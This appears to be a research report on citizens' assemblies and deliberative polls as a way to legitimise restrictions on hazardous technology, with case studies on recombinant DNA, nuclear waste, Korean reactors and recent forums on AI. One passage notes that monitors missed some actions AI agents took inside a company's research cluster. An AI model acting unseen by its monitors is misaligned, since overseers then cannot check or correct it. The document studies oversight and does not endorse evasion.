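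Governments often adopt only part of what a forum recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 forums in which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some implemented and one in ten had none. Germann and colleagues report that in Van Dijk and Lefevere's own experiment, rejecting both of a forum's two recommendations did more damage than rejecting one. A government could easily adopt only part of a forum's advice on AI, for example by accepting an assembly's call to pause training but dropping its conditions for ending the pause. It is unclear how people would react if governments did this repeatedly. Germann and colleagues found no backlash after a single rejection, but they suspect that repeated rejections could cause one.

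If a forum's advice were binding, politicians could not reject it, but the public does not seem keen on the idea. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger ran identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, asking people to judge forums with randomly varied features. In all three countries, respondents were very reluctant to give forums power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large membership or a large majority behind each recommendation. People who had taken part in a forum were more favourable, as were those who trusted their fellow citizens but not politicians. Most people apparently want politicians to be able to overrule a forum, but some of them will resent it when politicians do.

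### A restriction during an emergency

A COVID-19 lockdown is closer to an AI restriction than basic income or transport policy is, because the government takes away some freedom to reduce a danger. *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) reports an April 2020 experiment in which 1,047 Americans and 1,041 Britons read a realistic news item saying that the government had extended the lockdown until 15 May. For one group, the item added that 1,000 randomly chosen citizens had recommended the extension after five days of online meetings with medical experts and economists. Other groups read that the extension followed a recommendation from politicians or an open online consultation, or read nothing about how the government had decided. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, their willingness to comply with the lockdown "for as long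 as it takes".

Reading about the assembly did not make British respondents more willing to comply. Willingness averaged 8.76 out of 10 among those who read nothing about the process and about 0.19 points less among those who read about the assembly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.41 to +0.03, which makes a gain as large as the Irish one unlikely. However, most respondents were willing to comply from the start, which left little room for a gain and means the experiment provides less evidence than the Irish one about people on the losing side.

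The effect varied with people's trust in citizens' assemblies. Among those with the least trust, predicted willingness to comply was 7.9 without the assembly and 7.1 with it. Among those with the most trust, it was 9.4 without the assembly and 9.6 with it. Muradova and Suiter call these effects modest, but a government would have reason to worry about the drop, because it occurred among people who were already less willing to comply.

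Willingness fell among respondents with the least authoritarian attitudes, while those who favour strong government in an emergency were unaffected. Before the experiment, Muradova and Suiter had expected the second group to react most, because stopping to consult citizens might make a crisis look less serious. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assembly put people off by looking indecisive. People who dislike heavy-handed measures may instead have resented seeing fellow citizens endorse one, but the experiment did not test this.

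The lockdown results give little reason to expect that an assembly's endorsement would increase compliance if a dangerous model had to be shut down within hours. A longer restriction, with time for public argument, is more like the Irish scenario.

### Who the members are

People may accept a forum's conclusion partly because its members seem like ordinary people. In 2019, 1,018 people in Northern Ireland read about 49 citizens who had met in Belfast to consider whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. Each additional point respondents gave on an 11-point scale of how far the members were "people like me" was associated with 0.57 more points of willingness to accept the forum's conclusion. This held after allowing for respondents' own views on staying. Muradova and Suiter treat the finding as support for MacKenzie and Warren's idea of the forum as a trusted proxy. But it is a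 correlation, and people who already liked the idea of a forum may have felt closer to its members.

A second Irish experiment, in late 2022, gives better evidence because it varied the assembly's membership. Its 1,308 participants read about the same basic income proposal, and the decision again went against all of them. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by around 0.6 standard deviations. Over-representing university graduates by just five percentage points removed about half of the gain in fairness and more than two-thirds of the gain in acceptance. When people who initially disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by 20 points, the assembly had no benefit.

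Respondents in that experiment learned the exact size of the imbalance, which members of the public seldom do. But a company that stood to lose from a restriction would have a strong reason to look for an imbalance and publicise it. An assembly on AI that attracted unusually many people already worried about the technology would be easy to criticise on these grounds.

Explaining how carefully a forum was run may not win people over. Már and Gastil's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (2021) reports survey experiments in three US states on the Citizens' Initiative Review, the format Oregon's forums use to write their statements for voters. Respondents were on average unsure about these forums or leaned towards distrust. People of colour, poorer people and younger people trusted them more than white, richer and older people did. Specific information about the forums' design did not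 make them seem more legitimate, and one result suggested that hearing about balanced partisan testimony lowered trust. People may notice when a forum is biased but give it little credit for being well run.

### Persuading people before they lose

A forum can also make a restriction easier to accept by changing minds about the restriction itself, so that fewer people are unhappy with the outcome. The Citizens' Initiative Review has a better record on this. Már and Gastil found that its statements could sway voters and improve their knowledge beyond what they learned from an ordinary voter pamphlet. These effects depended little on whether voters trusted the forum. Presumably some readers took a useful fact or argument from the statement and cared little about who had written it. If so, it is harder to accuse them of blind deference, since they were weighing reasons for themselves.

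Other experiments suggest that the influence depends on the issue. In one study, Ingham and Levin found that learning about a forum moved people's policy opinions towards those of its members. In another, on the retirement age and the cap on US payroll taxes, they found only partial support for this effect, and thought the issue and the strength of people's existing attitudes might explain the difference. *Mini-publics and public opinion* (Boulianne, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 400 people recruited by random telephone dialling. Hearing about a forum increased support for promoting energy-efficient buildings but did not change attitudes on another question about construction. In both experiments, people who heard about the forum felt more able to influence politics.

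A forum can persuade only people who have heard of it. Már and Gastil observe that most forums influence neither policy nor public opinion. Irish media covered the country's assemblies unusually widely, yet only about two-thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–2018 assembly. In a survey experiment, every participant reads about the forum just before answering, so the measured effects are probably larger than those a forum on AI would have on a public that had mostly not heard of it.

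### How far the findings carry over to AI

None of these experiments involved a decision about AI. The finding most likely to apply to AI is probably that most of a forum's benefit depends on the government following its advice, since this held in both the Irish and Belgian experiments, which covered different topics. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the Irish experiments compared an assembly with a parliament acting alone, whereas a company usually makes the decision about restricting AI at present. If people regard OpenAI's judgement of its own models as less legitimate than a parliament's vote, a forum could add more legitimacy than it did in Ireland, though a forum that OpenAI paid for might add none.

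A lockdown fails if millions of people ignore it, but the people who must obey a training pause are mostly executives and engineers at the few companies that can train a frontier model. No experiment described here sampled them, and their reasons for complying would include fines and what their rivals do. Public acceptance would matter more for how long a pause lasted, because frustrated users could press politicians to end it or switch to models it didn't cover.

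Researchers could test much of this with an inexpensive survey experiment. Respondents would read about a specific restriction, such as a six-month delay to a model they might want to use. The researchers would randomly vary whether a company, a regulator or a legislature had imposed it, and whether a forum had recommended it. They would need about 325 respondents who opposed the restriction for each version being compared, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect on acceptance as large as the Irish one. A second survey some months later could show whether any increase in acceptance had lasted.

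## What happened when citizens were asked to stop, restrict or restart a hazardous technology?

Governments have put decisions about hazardous technology to real citizen forums, not just the imaginary ones described in survey experiments. In 1976, a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recommended letting genetic research go ahead with extra safeguards. In 2016, a South Australian jury rejected a plan to store foreign nuclear waste, and in 2017, a South Korean forum voted to finish two nuclear reactors that the president had promised to scrap. The Cambridge and Korean forums met while the work was on hold, as would a forum advising on when a company could resume training an AI model.

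### Cambridge: genetic research, 1976–1977

By the mid-1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released safety guidelines for this "recombinant DNA" research on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 (least) to P4 (most). A P3 laboratory had air locks, limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for riskier genetic work, and Cambridge Day reports that members of Harvard's own biology faculty raised concerns.

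The city council held a public hearing on the day the guidelines came out. In *Hypothetical Risk*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) transcript of the council's hearings, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and MIT agreed to comply, and less hazardous experiments could continue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days, for a total of about seven months.

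Meanwhile the council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan explained (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

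Sullivan instead approached residents himself, so the members were not chosen by lot. He named nine people: the city's health commissioner, an infectious-disease doctor, a nurse and social worker, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a hospital's board, a policy researcher from Tufts University, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and two former city councillors. Later accounts give the number as seven or eight, perhaps because the commissioner was also the person the board had to advise. None of the nine did laboratory research on DNA, but they were not a representative sample of the city.

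The board considered whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health, but not whether scientists should alter genes at all. It could hire consultants, obtain laboratory plans, ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees and take questions from residents. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 before reaching a unanimous verdict, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

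The board reported on 21 December 1976 that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additional safeguards. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and that his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. Praise from both sides is better evidence of a fair process than praise from the winners alone, although Wald was praising how the board had worked and still disagreed with its conclusion.

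The council made the board's recommendations law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Vellucci had fought for a complete ban but voted for the ordinance after losing, according to The Harvard Crimson. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all P3 experiments to use host organisms of at least "EK2" standard, weakened to make them unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Institutions had to test the resulting organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether any were living in workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses. Their safety committees had to include a member from the community with no ties to the institution.

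The ordinance also banned any experiment that the NIH thought needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. If the NIH later decided that a type of experiment needed less containment, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee still had to approve the change. A university could easily have paid the fine for violations, which was $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Time called these standards "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones. The National Library of Medicine also describes them as going further, and mentions safety requirements for workers and technicians on the safety committees. For most P3 researchers the difference was probably modest. But the board's verdict was partly a restriction, because a scientist who wanted to do P4 work had to do it somewhere else.

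In October 1978, members of the city's biohazards committee toured Harvard's new $600,000 containment laboratory to check compliance (Chira, 1978, *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*). Two years later, the council revived the review board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The original rules concerned research, and companies now wanted to make products with the same technique.

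### South Australia: foreign nuclear waste, 2016

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia set up a facility for nuclear waste from other countries. The plan involved 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to an opponent's article in The Ecologist, *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*. The state had an unemployment problem, and its government hoped the project would bring money and jobs.

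The government first convened a small citizens' jury to decide what the public needed to discuss. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, records that the organisers invited 25,000 randomly selected households. The 52 jurors chose four topics: safety, consent, trust and economics. A much larger jury then considered when, if ever, the state could take in other countries' nuclear waste for storage and disposal.

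The invitation, newDemocracy's *The Second Citizens’ Jury for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission’s Report* (2016), put this question on its first page and offered each juror $500. The newDemocracy Foundation designed the process and planned to draw 350 people from those who accepted, matching the census on characteristics such as age and gender. The premier, Jay Weatherill, promised to put the jury's unedited report before parliament and respond publicly, but did not promise to follow it. In the end, 328 people deliberated over three weekends in October and November.

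Two-thirds of the jurors did not want the state to take the waste "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). A minority supported further investigation. In their 50-page report, the jurors raised concerns about the economics, safety, trust and a lack of consent, particularly among Aboriginal people. Some news reports give the jury's size as 350, which is the number the organisers had planned. The campaign document *Loud and Clear* puts the vote against at 70 per cent, but it also quotes the jury's report, which gives two-thirds.

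Distrust of the government had built up before the jury met. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) reports that a government agency distributed one-sided publicity about the plan, although newDemocracy had advised against "selling" an outcome. Jurors brought examples to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. Carson, who was newDemocracy's research director, thought the material made their accusation plausible. Speakers on the first day then spent their time defending the royal commission's procedures and said too little about what the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium several hundred metres underground.

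The way witnesses were chosen made matters worse. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who gave evidence to the jury and wanted the state to keep investigating the plan, describes the process in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (2016). A group of 12 organisations proposed 160 possible witnesses, and jurors received a short biography of each. Five of the organisations opposed the plan and only a couple supported it. Late on the second day, the organisers stuck another 40 names on a wall without biographies and gave each juror five stickers to vote with.

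The vote selected no economist who could explain the commission's financial model, so the organisers added two witnesses, including Mike Young, an economist who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on the modelling. Manning counted 12 minutes for Young and more than 100 for the model's critics. Some jurors complained of bias in the opposite direction. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) links to a juror's account of organisers breaking their published rules to control the choice of witnesses. Both complaints may refer partly to the same episode, because adding witnesses after a vote to restore balance can look like interference to the other side.

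The jurors had some reason to doubt the economics. Manning himself reports that the commission wanted further work to test its model. That doubt would justify delaying the decision, but two-thirds of the jury chose "never". Jurors who distrusted the government may have expected it to commission and publicise the next study too, in which case more evidence could not have reassured them.

Manning suspects that opponents of nuclear power accepted the invitation more often because they were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson replies that roughly 5 per cent of jurors held strong views, about what she would expect in the wider population. That is about 16 of the 328 jurors, who would have had to persuade some 200 others to produce a two-thirds majority. People with mild doubts may still have been more likely to accept, and a survey of attitudes before selection would have helped to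 settle this.

A small, organised group can still affect other members. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to mean "no", and Carson recorded around 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. She also blamed the schedule. The government allowed six months for a statewide consultation that she thought needed two years, and late-running sessions left less time for writing. With hindsight, she would have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people and then brought them together. She believed the final jury had only four Indigenous members, which is too few to show the range of Aboriginal opinion when Aboriginal consent was a central issue.

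The heads of democracyCo, which ran the jury, defended it against critics who had turned against citizens' juries after this one failed to advance the government's agenda (their article is quoted in Equality by Lot's *The solution to the ills of citizen juries is more citizen juries*, 2016). Carson also takes the verdict as evidence that juries don't automatically approve what a government wants. The verdict does show that the government could not control the result, but a jury can be independent of its sponsor and still be poorly informed.

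On 14 November, a week after the verdict, Weatherill announced a referendum, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). By then the opposition leader had declared the plan dead. Weatherill also declared it dead in 2017, according to an article on the activist website linksunten. The head of the state's main business group attributed the plan's failure to the jury and the opposition party together. That seems fair, since the project would have been hard to sustain without the support of both.

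### Self-selected and recruited participants in Britain

Self-selection is a bigger problem when organisers do not use a lottery. In 2003 Britain held GM Nation?, a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, with open meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could complete. According to the campaign website GMWatch, respondents said on 54 per cent of the 36,557 returned forms that nobody should ever grow GM crops in the UK, and on only 8 per cent that they would happily eat GM food.

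Researchers evaluating the debate commissioned a separate survey of 1,363 people chosen to resemble the British population. It found 36 per cent opposed to GM food (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004)). The two questionnaires asked different things, so the 54 and 36 per cent figures are only roughly comparable. Even among the survey respondents, 85 per cent thought too little was known about long-term health effects, while 45 per cent saw possible future benefits for consumers (Ipsos' *GM Food*).

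The organisers had also recruited ten discussion groups, leaving out people who knew much about GM or had been involved in the dispute. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, according to the Open University, so that the organisers could compare its members with the people who came to public meetings. The recruited participants began less committed to either side. But attitudes hardened the more people engaged with the subject, according to the official conclusions reported in Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). An informed random sample might therefore have been more hostile to GM food than the survey respondents were, but less hostile than the people who filled in the forms.

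### South Korea: two unfinished reactors, 2017

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. The work was 28.8 per cent complete according to IDE-JETRO's *Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia* (2018), or 29.5 per cent according to Nuclear Engineering International, which put the cost so far at 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). In June, Moon set up a committee to organise a deliberative poll instead of cancelling the reactors at once. He promised to respect its recommendation, according to Aju Business Daily.

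Construction stopped for three months while the public considered whether to resume it. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the reactors' operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, expected maintaining the site and equipment during the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), roughly 6 per cent of what the project had already cost. The government therefore knew in advance roughly what it would pay for the deliberation.

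The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and drew 500 from those willing to take part, using quotas for gender, age and initial opinion on the reactors. The opinion quota prevented either side from being overrepresented, which South Australia's age and gender quotas could not do. Participedia reports that 478 people came to the orientation in September and 471 stayed to vote, a dropout rate of less than 2 per cent.

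Members received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter arguing its case. Members also heard expert presentations and held discussions, ending with a session from 13 to 15 October. The committee surveyed opinion four times.

In the final survey, 59.5 per cent of members (about 280 people) favoured resuming construction of the Shin-Kori reactors and 40.5 per cent (about 191) opposed it (Jung, 2017). If the members had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would have been about 4.4 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the majority. But 53.2 per cent also supported the government's policy of reducing nuclear power (NucNet, 2017), so at least 60 members, or about one in eight, must have supported both that policy and finishing the reactors.

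This is consistent. Finishing a reactor that is nearly 30 per cent complete costs less than building a new one, so someone could reasonably want these two to be the last. Some members may have treated the money already spent as a reason to continue, though it was not a good one in itself, since cancellation would not have recovered it.

Moon had committed himself beforehand to following the result, and he accepted it within days even though it was unwelcome to him. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he promised to resume construction quickly and asked people who had supported his election pledge to respect the recommendation. French president Emmanuel Macron made a similar promise to his country's climate convention and then dropped several of its proposals.

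The dispute continued in court after the vote. Greenpeace and nearby residents were challenging the reactors' construction permit, and Baek's *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval* reports that they lost in the Supreme Court only in August 2021. Even after a forum has advised on whether a project is worth its risks, a court still has to decide whether the permit was lawful.

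Residents also had reason to object to the forum's membership. Ulsan has a little over 2 per cent of South Korea's population, so a nationally proportional sample of 471 would include only about 11 people from there. Each would have the same vote as a participant from Seoul, hundreds of kilometres away, who faced much less danger from an accident. If people who bear a risk should have a say, those who bear most of it arguably should have more say than this. But if the poll had over-represented them, it would no longer have measured national opinion.

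### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Two of the three forums allowed the technology to go ahead, so neither companies nor campaigners can assume that citizens will always vote for a ban. Three well-known cases cannot show how often forums restrict a technology, however. South Australia's jury could refuse without closing anything, whereas a refusal in Korea meant abandoning a partly built project. A forum deciding whether to end a pause on a half-trained model would be closer to the Korean case, while one deciding whether to allow a new kind of model at all would be closer to the South Australian one.

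Control over the evidence also differed. In Korea, the opposing sides wrote their own chapters of the briefing material, and Cambridge's board could request documents directly from the universities. In South Australia, the government's publicity gave people a reason to disbelieve its case. An AI company could face the same distrust if it paid for advertisements about a model's benefits while a forum was considering that model.

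All three governments could act on the answer because they had authority over a particular place. The position with frontier AI is more mixed.

| Condition | Cambridge | South Australia | South Korea | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical site | University laboratories | A proposed underground store | Two unfinished reactors | Data centres for training, but finished models are files that people can copy |
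| Power to enforce the result | City council | State government and parliament | National government | Some in the EU, little in US federal law |
| Activity on hold during deliberation | Yes, for P3 and P4 work | Nothing yet existed | Yes, for three months | Only if a company or government arranges it |
| Could it go ahead elsewhere? | Yes | Yes, if another place took the waste | Not these reactors | Yes |

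The first condition holds fairly well for training. Training a frontier model requires a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and officials can find one. Inspecting it is harder than inspecting Harvard's laboratory, because a row of servers looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Inspectors would need access to computing records and people who could interpret them. After training, the condition largely fails. Someone can copy a model's weights to another country in hours, and once a model has leaked, officials trying to restrict its use have no single site to close.

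Enforcement depends on where the company operates. A forum that wanted to stop a training run in the United States would currently need the company's cooperation. Cambridge is a partly encouraging precedent, since Harvard and MIT observed a voluntary moratorium before the ordinance existed, but the council could have legislated if they had refused. A company has less reason to comply with a forum's request when Congress has passed no law and may not pass one.

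Cambridge could not stop the research nationally either. Universities across the country were already preparing P3 laboratories, so a local ban would have sent some of the work elsewhere. The council could still protect its residents from an accident in their own city, which was its main purpose. A country that paused frontier training alone would get much less protection, because a model trained abroad could harm its residents through the internet.

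A forum would have time to work only if a pause were arranged. Cambridge's moratorium lasted about seven months, and Korea's suspension lasted three. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. A forum on the Korean timetable would have required the company to wait about eight times as long.

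## What have citizens concluded when they deliberated about AI?

Forums on AI have mostly accepted the technology and attached conditions to its use. Their members want a person to make or approve important decisions, they want to know when they are dealing with a machine, and they want independent checks on the systems. Organisers have asked them about chatbots, public services and personal assistants but, on the public record, have not asked whether a company should stop training a frontier model. Citizens in Cambridge and South Korea were asked whether a suspended activity should resume, but no forum on AI has yet faced such a choice.

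### Four forums since 2025

| Forum | Organisers | Participants | Subject | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | 202 from across the country, 52 from Colorado | A Colorado law on decision-making algorithms | 273 and 67 people |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | The same Stanford lab, with six companies | 503 from the United States and India | What AI agents should do, and with which safeguards | None reported |
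| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva | 40 from French-speaking Switzerland | AI in society generally | None reported |
| Snohomish County assembly, May and June 2026 | Civic Genius, a non-profit, to advise the county council | 40 at the start, apparently 29 at the vote | The county government's own use of AI | None reported |

The October 2025 poll tested proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative systems such as chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop these algorithms and the organisations that deploy them. The control groups let the lab separate the effect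 of deliberation from that of the month's news. The Colorado sample had only 52 people, so its estimates of opinion have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the national sample.

The industry-wide forum was also a deliberative poll, this time about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names the corporate partners as Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, all of which had a commercial interest in the answers. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants met online in small groups and asked experts questions.

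*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes in unusual detail how EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, recruited its assembly. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 completed a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from them by weighted lottery. The volunteers were better educated than the respondents as a whole (49 per cent had been to university, against 44 per cent) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7 per cent against 11). The lottery reduced the share of graduates to 37.5 per cent, but it could not correct for whatever kept nine in ten people from completing the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who felt they knew too little.

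Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held its assembly after local journalists revealed how city officials in the area were using ChatGPT. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that Civic Genius sent 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 each for three weekends' work.

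Accounts differ on how many people took part. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives 40 residents at the first weekend, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* repeats the number. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, counts 29. The voting fits the lower figure, because one recommendation fell short of the required 80 per cent with 79 per cent, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with 40. If 11 people dropped out, the assembly lost over a quarter of its members, a far higher share than South Korea's reactor forum lost.

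### Conditions that most members supported

The Snohomish assembly passed 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Members wanted humans always to make the final decision when the county uses AI. They also wanted staff to disclose when AI had helped answer a resident's email, and legal recourse for people whose data leaks. They recommended an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member told KNKX that the board should classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it. The county council received the report on 8 July 2026. It had promised to respond to the recommendations but had not committed to adopting any of them.

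The industry-wide forum reached a similar position on human control. Participants in both countries were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle complicated medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

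In Switzerland, the members summarised their view of AI as "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, new legislation with an independent body to audit compliance, and a task force on cybercrime. They also proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. This would make companies pay for a social cost of AI, but it differs from ordinary legal liability because nobody would have to prove that a provider had done anything wrong.

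Human approval and disclosure have the widest support. Majorities backed them in forums held in different countries and by different sponsors. In Snohomish, they needed support from at least 24 of 29 members, some of whom had arrived wanting the county to use no AI. Independent oversight also had strong support in Snohomish and Switzerland, where members could write their own proposals.

Jobs were more divisive. In Snohomish, a recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class" failed by one vote. Jessica Rhodes, who described herself as "very against AI", told KNKX that the county could not reasonably keep every employee while paying for a system that did their work. Because recommendations needed a high level of support to pass, the final list showed less disagreement than the discussion had, although the report also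 listed several dozen recommendations that won between 50 and 80 per cent support.

Members also found it hard to agree on an acceptable error rate. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time. Others thought this far too lenient and preferred about 5 per cent. None of the four forums is known to have come closer to setting a risk threshold that triggers a halt. The disagreement was about values as much as statistics, since a 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable in a system that sorts emails but appalling in one that helps a 911 operator.

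It is unclear how much deliberation contributed to the support for human approval, because people also support it without deliberating. While the industry-wide forum was in preparation, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Before the Swiss assembly met, 90 per cent of respondents to the Swiss survey agreed that AI systems should always make clear that they are machines. The forums seem to have turned these preferences into rules without reversing them.

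Human approval is also easier to arrange for a purchase or a benefits decision than for a frontier model in training. A user can check a payment before it goes through, but nobody can approve every action that thousands of agents take inside a company's research cluster. Monitors can miss some of those actions, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. A forum that wanted human control over such a system would have to specify which actions need approval and what should happen when the people in charge can't see those actions.

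### Does deliberation make people more restrictive?

On the evidence so far, deliberation makes people somewhat more favourable to AI, especially to particular uses of it. The clearest test comes from Norway, where Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll on the public sector's use of AI in deciding where refugees should settle, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. The abstract, in the Stanford CDDRL collection *Science and Technology*, reports that participants were more supportive overall of these uses after learning about them. The experiment had a control group and surveyed people before and after, so outside events probably didn't cause the change.

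These uses were serious, since a wrong parole decision can keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous. But a government can try out an algorithm in one office, compare its decisions with those of officials and withdraw it if it does badly. Coming to accept AI under those conditions does not mean accepting it where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

Stanford CDDRL reports that views of AI's impact also became more positive at Meta's October 2023 forum on generative AI, notably among people who had known little about AI, and that the views of users and non-users moved closer together. The forum involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a separate control group in each country. It asked, for example, whether chatbots should resemble humans and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships.

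The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. The average change was statistically significant among the 39 who answered the exit questionnaire, but there was no control group, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian result. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. One of the assembly's proposals was to secure long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel pushed, though a speaker can still influence people who think he is fair.

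However, people can come to like AI more without wanting fewer restrictions. The Swiss group became more favourable to AI and still asked for legislation, audits and a tax. A person might learn that a medical system saves lives and, for that reason, want a regulator to inspect it. To test whether deliberation makes people want fewer restrictions, researchers would have to ask participants and a control group about specific rules before and after the deliberation. Stanford's October 2025 poll had the right design, but the lab's summary gives no figures for how opinions changed.

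Accounts from Snohomish suggest how views can shift. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, came hoping to help the county get the most out of AI and told reporters that he had learned to consider its social effects as well. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quotes Hillary Moralez, who had hoped she "could basically just stop everything" but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". She also came to see how AI could help, for example with translation. Her change sounds partly like persuasion, but it may also have been partly resignation, since the county was already using AI and the assembly's question was how it should do so. When one group saw the list of tools already in use, a member asked why they were there at all.

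Deliberation does not always soften attitudes to a technology. In Britain's debate on GM crops, people became more sceptical the more they engaged with the subject. One possible reason for the difference is that most people get something from AI, whereas shoppers could see little benefit from GM food. In the Swiss survey, 87 per cent of respondents had used an AI tool and 62 per cent were satisfied with what they had used. If this explanation is right, members of a forum on an unreleased model with dangerous hacking abilities might also become more sceptical, because they would hear a great deal about the danger and would have had no experience of the benefits.

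### Why polls look more hostile to AI

Opinion polls in 2026 show more worry. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". In January, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6 per cent said too slowly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

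The forums do not contradict these polls, because their organisers asked about something else. A person can think the industry is moving too fast and also think that the county should use AI to translate its letters. The Swiss assembly provides the best evidence of a considered view on speed, since its members raised the subject themselves. They wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and urged politicians to act faster. None of their proposals would slow the technology down. Some of the Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may also want politicians to act faster, while others would like a halt, and the poll question does not distinguish between them.

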